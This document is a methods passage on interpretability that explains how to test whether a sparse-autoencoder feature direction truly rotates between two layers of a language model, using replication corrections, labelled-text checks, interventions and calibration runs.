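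The correction can't remove an error that every seed repeats, because retraining doesn't reveal it. If every SAE at layer 9 learns d + 0.75u through absorption while the model still uses d, the corrected cosine is 0.80, an apparent rotation of 37°.

Shared errors can hide drift too. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derive an extra term for errors that two measurements have in common. The equivalent for directions is

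(c + g) √(R₈R₉)

where g is the average dot product between the errors at the two layers. If g is 0.1, an observed cosine of 0.60 implies a true cosine of 0.70, or 45° of drift. SAEs that start from the same seed at both layers could have such errors. To avoid this, the researcher should compare SAEs with different seeds at layers 8 and 9.

Selecting only good matches also distorts the correction. Suppose four pairs of SAEs at layer 9 give cosines of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, which average 0.70. If the researcher keeps only matches above 0.7, the average rises to 0.83. Leaving out the failed match alone raises the expected cosine without drift from 0.75 to 0.82 and the estimated drift from 37° to 43°.

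Choosing the pair because its cosine is low also exaggerates drift. If none of 16,384 latents had drifted, and their cosines varied normally around 0.75, about 370 would still fall below 0.67. Choosing each latent's successor by its cosine understates drift, because the highest of thousands of cosines tends to be too high. The researcher should choose the pair by its activations, using one set of SAEs, and then measure the cosines with a new set.

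Suvorikova and colleagues likewise use separate data to choose which groups of latents to compare. They then calculate confidence intervals by resampling documents. These intervals treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so they don't measure how much a direction would change if the SAEs were trained with another seed.

### The same tokens and normalization

Next, the researcher should check that the SAEs at both layers were trained on the same tokens and on activations processed in the same way. For example, if the layer 9 activations included the next block's normalization gains, the researcher should remove the gains and repeat the measurement. A corrected cosine of 0.98 after this change would rule out the drift claim. The researcher could still report that the gains change the feature's direction in the next block's input.

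The feature may also have rotated along with the other features. If removing the shared rotation raises the corrected cosine from 0.80 to 0.98, the feature's direction did turn by 37°, but the feature didn't drift relative to the others.

Directions in one model can turn at very different rates, so the size of the shared part needs measuring. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, the only direction that didn't turn rapidly was one for risk-taking personas, which still had a cosine of about 0.4–0.5 with its earlier version after 14–16 layers.

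### Several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels

The researcher now repeats the comparison with other dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents. The corrected cosines matter more than the raw ones because replication also changes with these settings. If the replication levels fall to 0.60 and 0.50 in a larger dictionary, the expected cosine without drift is 0.55, and a raw cosine of 0.44 gives the same corrected value of 0.80 as before.

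Corrected cosines between 0.76 and 0.84 at every setting would support the claim. If the corrected cosine were 0.80 in small dictionaries and 0.98 in large ones, a broad latent would most likely have split into narrower ones. The researcher would then have to drop the claim about the feature, but could still say that small SAEs learn different directions at the two layers.

### When single latents don't replicate

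The measurement-unit latents replicate well enough to compare individual directions. If their replication levels were 0.30 and 0.20, the expected cosine without drift would be only 0.24. An error of 0.05 in the observed cosine would then change the corrected cosine by 0.20, making any claim about a single direction unreliable.

The researcher could instead compare the subspaces that groups of unstable latents span. Suppose a 50-dimensional subspace from one layer 8 SAE captures 80% of the squared length of the unstable directions in another layer 8 SAE, and the same comparison between two layer 9 SAEs also gives 80%. If the figure between layers is 78%, there is no sign that the subspace changed. If it is 50%, the researcher can say that the subspace changed between the layers, but not that the measurement-unit feature drifted.

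In 768 dimensions, a random subspace of this size would capture about 7%, but real activations don't fill the space evenly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that a layer's outputs in a Llama model clustered in about 500–800 of its 4,096 dimensions. The study also paired outputs of adjacent layers on different tokens, so that a shared token couldn't make them similar. The cosine similarities between paired outputs had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the 0.016 expected for random directions. The researcher should likewise measure the chance level for subspaces by comparing unrelated groups of latents from the same SAEs.

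Gerasimov and colleagues offer a possible way to recover individual features. In their simulation, they clustered examples with only one active unstable latent, which partly recovered the true directions. Whether this works on language models is unknown.

### An estimate without a dictionary

To check for errors that all SAEs share, the researcher writes pairs of sentences such as "The road is twelve kilometres long" and "The road is twelve houses long", then calculates the difference of means at each layer. The layer 8 estimate uses half the pairs and the layer 9 estimate the other half, so that their errors are independent.

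Varshney gives a formula for how well estimates from two halves should agree. Let each set contain n texts, and let ρ be the distance between the two sets' true means divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate within a set. In d dimensions, the expected cosine is about

1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Each half has n/2 texts per set, so the squared length of the error averages 4/κ times that of the true difference. The formula then follows from R = 1/(1 + v). Varshney measured agreement of 0.98 to 0.99 on harmful and harmless instructions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 texts per set, which matches the formula. Other concepts may be much harder to separate.

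If the halves agree at 0.96 at both layers and the cosine between layers is 0.77, the corrected cosine is 0.80, which matches the SAEs' result. If the cosine between layers is 0.96 instead, the labelled texts show no drift, and the researcher should drop the claim unless they have reason to think the texts also differ in some other, more stable feature. Without the drift claim, the researcher can still report that the SAEs learn different directions at the two layers.

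As another check, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) subtracted one estimated direction from another and used held-out texts to test whether the remainder still ranked new patients. If the two estimates differ only by noise, the remainder should rank those patients no better than chance.

For the measurement-unit feature, the researcher would scale both directions to length 1 and subtract the layer 8 direction from the layer 9 direction. If the true directions are d and 0.8d + 0.6u, the remainder is −0.2d + 0.6u. At layer 9, where the feature contributes d + 0.75u, sentences with units score 0.25 higher along the remainder than sentences without them. At layer 8, where the feature contributes d, they score 0.2 lower. The remainder should not separate the two groups at either layer if there is no drift and the estimates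 are equally accurate at both layers.

The cosine between two difference-of-means directions can also be high without reflecting the labelled concept. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the cosine between such directions for sycophancy and lying with a permutation baseline, whose 95th percentile ranged from 0.30 to 0.50 across six models. If the measurement-unit directions had a cosine of only 0.4, shuffling the labels would show whether anything of the original direction remained. If nothing did, it would be more accurate to say that a different direction represents units at layer 9 than that the original direction turned.

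### An intervention

Only layer 9's attention block and MLP can change the residual stream between layers 8 and 9. If the direction really turned from d to d + 0.75u, one of them must write 0.75u on the relevant tokens. The researcher can measure their outputs on sentences with and without units. If neither block writes anything along u in response to units, the claim is wrong, and the difference must come from how the researcher estimated the directions.

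*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) uses a related measurement. It encodes the residual stream after a layer twice with the same SAE, once unchanged and once with the MLP's output subtracted. The difference between the two encodings is the MLP's effect on each latent, which the paper compares with decoder cosines.

To test whether the MLP depends on d to write u, the researcher removes d after layer 8 and reruns layer 9. If the MLP still writes u, the researcher can claim only that a second component appears on nearly the same tokens. If the MLP stops writing u, the strength of d in the unedited stream shows whether the feature gained a component or rotated.

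A study that tests many pairs can report both how many pass an intervention test and how many have a high cosine similarity, as Li recommends for comparisons between seeds. The two counts may differ a lot, and reporting only the higher one would overstate the evidence.

### Calibration runs

Before trusting the result, the researcher should run the whole procedure on data where the right answer is known. One run treats two sets of SAEs from layer 8 as if they came from different layers. With a replication level of 0.80, the cosine between the sets should also be about 0.80, and the corrected cosine should be 1.

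If the two sets differ only in their seeds, the correction will return a value near 1 almost automatically. The run is more informative if it reproduces the differences between the real layers. For example, if residual stream vectors are 20% longer at layer 9, the researcher can multiply the activations by 1.2 before training the second set. The run should also repeat the matching and selection steps. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, about 2% of latents should appear to have drifted. If 15% do, the cut-off is too lenient or some step creates false drift.

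The other run adds a known rotation. The researcher divides the coordinates of the layer 8 activations into pairs and rotates each pair by 37°, which turns every vector by exactly 37°. Features from SAEs trained on the rotated activations with new seeds should have a cosine of about 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 with the original features. The correction should raise this to 0.80, and fitting and removing the shared rotation should then raise it to 1.

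To test whether the method can detect one feature moving on its own, the researcher can rotate the activations only in the plane containing the feature's estimated direction and one other direction. Rotating the whole space doesn't test this. Because the estimate isn't perfect, a rotation in the plane may turn the feature by less than the full angle. For example, if the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction, and the rest of the true direction is perpendicular to the plane, a 37° rotation turns the feature by only about 33°, so 33° is the correct result.

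Neither run contains the companion feature that turns d into d + 0.75u. Good results in both would show that the procedure measures angles correctly, but only the intervention can show what caused an angle.

### Published protocols

Varshney's protocol is the closest published match, although it concerns quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Varshney compared the direction for refusing harmful requests before and after quantization, and measured the agreement between split halves inside each quantized model:

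| Precision | Cosine with original | Agreement between halves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | No detected movement |
| 4-bit | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | The direction rotated |

The standard deviation of the 4-bit agreement was 0.0052, so the cut-off was 0.9699. Measuring agreement inside each quantized model matters because quantization might make the estimates noisier without turning the direction. For the same reason, a drift study needs a replication level from each layer. Varshney tested only one small model, with simulated quantization, so the study is better evidence for the procedure than for how much quantization usually turns directions.

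Other published tests cover parts of the problem. Cao and colleagues gave every matching method the same 100 random pairs of latents per setup and had the language model judge them five times. This comparison can rank the methods, but it doesn't test whether a correctly matched feature changed direction. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite an anonymous benchmark, under review, that uses ablation and substitution to test matches between seeds.

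Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report consistency across seeds. If researchers reported it for each latent, it would provide the replication levels for a drift test. Song and colleagues also found that when consistency was higher, the matched latents had more similar explanations.

### Wording the claim

Varshney recommends reporting "no detected movement" rather than "preservation" when a cosine is within the noise. To claim that a direction stayed the same, a researcher would have to choose an acceptable margin in advance and show that any turn is smaller than that margin. If the observed cosine for the measurement-unit feature had been 0.72, the researcher could say only that the test detected no movement and would usually have missed turns below about 27°.

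For the observed cosine of 0.60, the appropriate wording depends on how many of the controls support the claim:

| Evidence | Appropriate wording |
|---|---|
| One SAE per layer | "The matched latents have a cosine of 0.60." |
| Replication levels, with the same tokens and normalization | "The SAEs' directions differ by more than retraining explains. The corrected angle is about 37°." |
| The same result at other settings and from labelled texts | "The direction associated with units of measurement differs by about 37° between layers 8 and 9." |
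| The MLP writes u but doesn't need d | "Another component appears on nearly the same tokens at layer 9." |
| The MLP needs d to write u, and d stays at full strength | "The layer 9 MLP responds to the feature by adding a component, which turns its combined direction." |
| The MLP needs d to write u, and part of d disappears | "Layer 9 rotates the feature's direction." |
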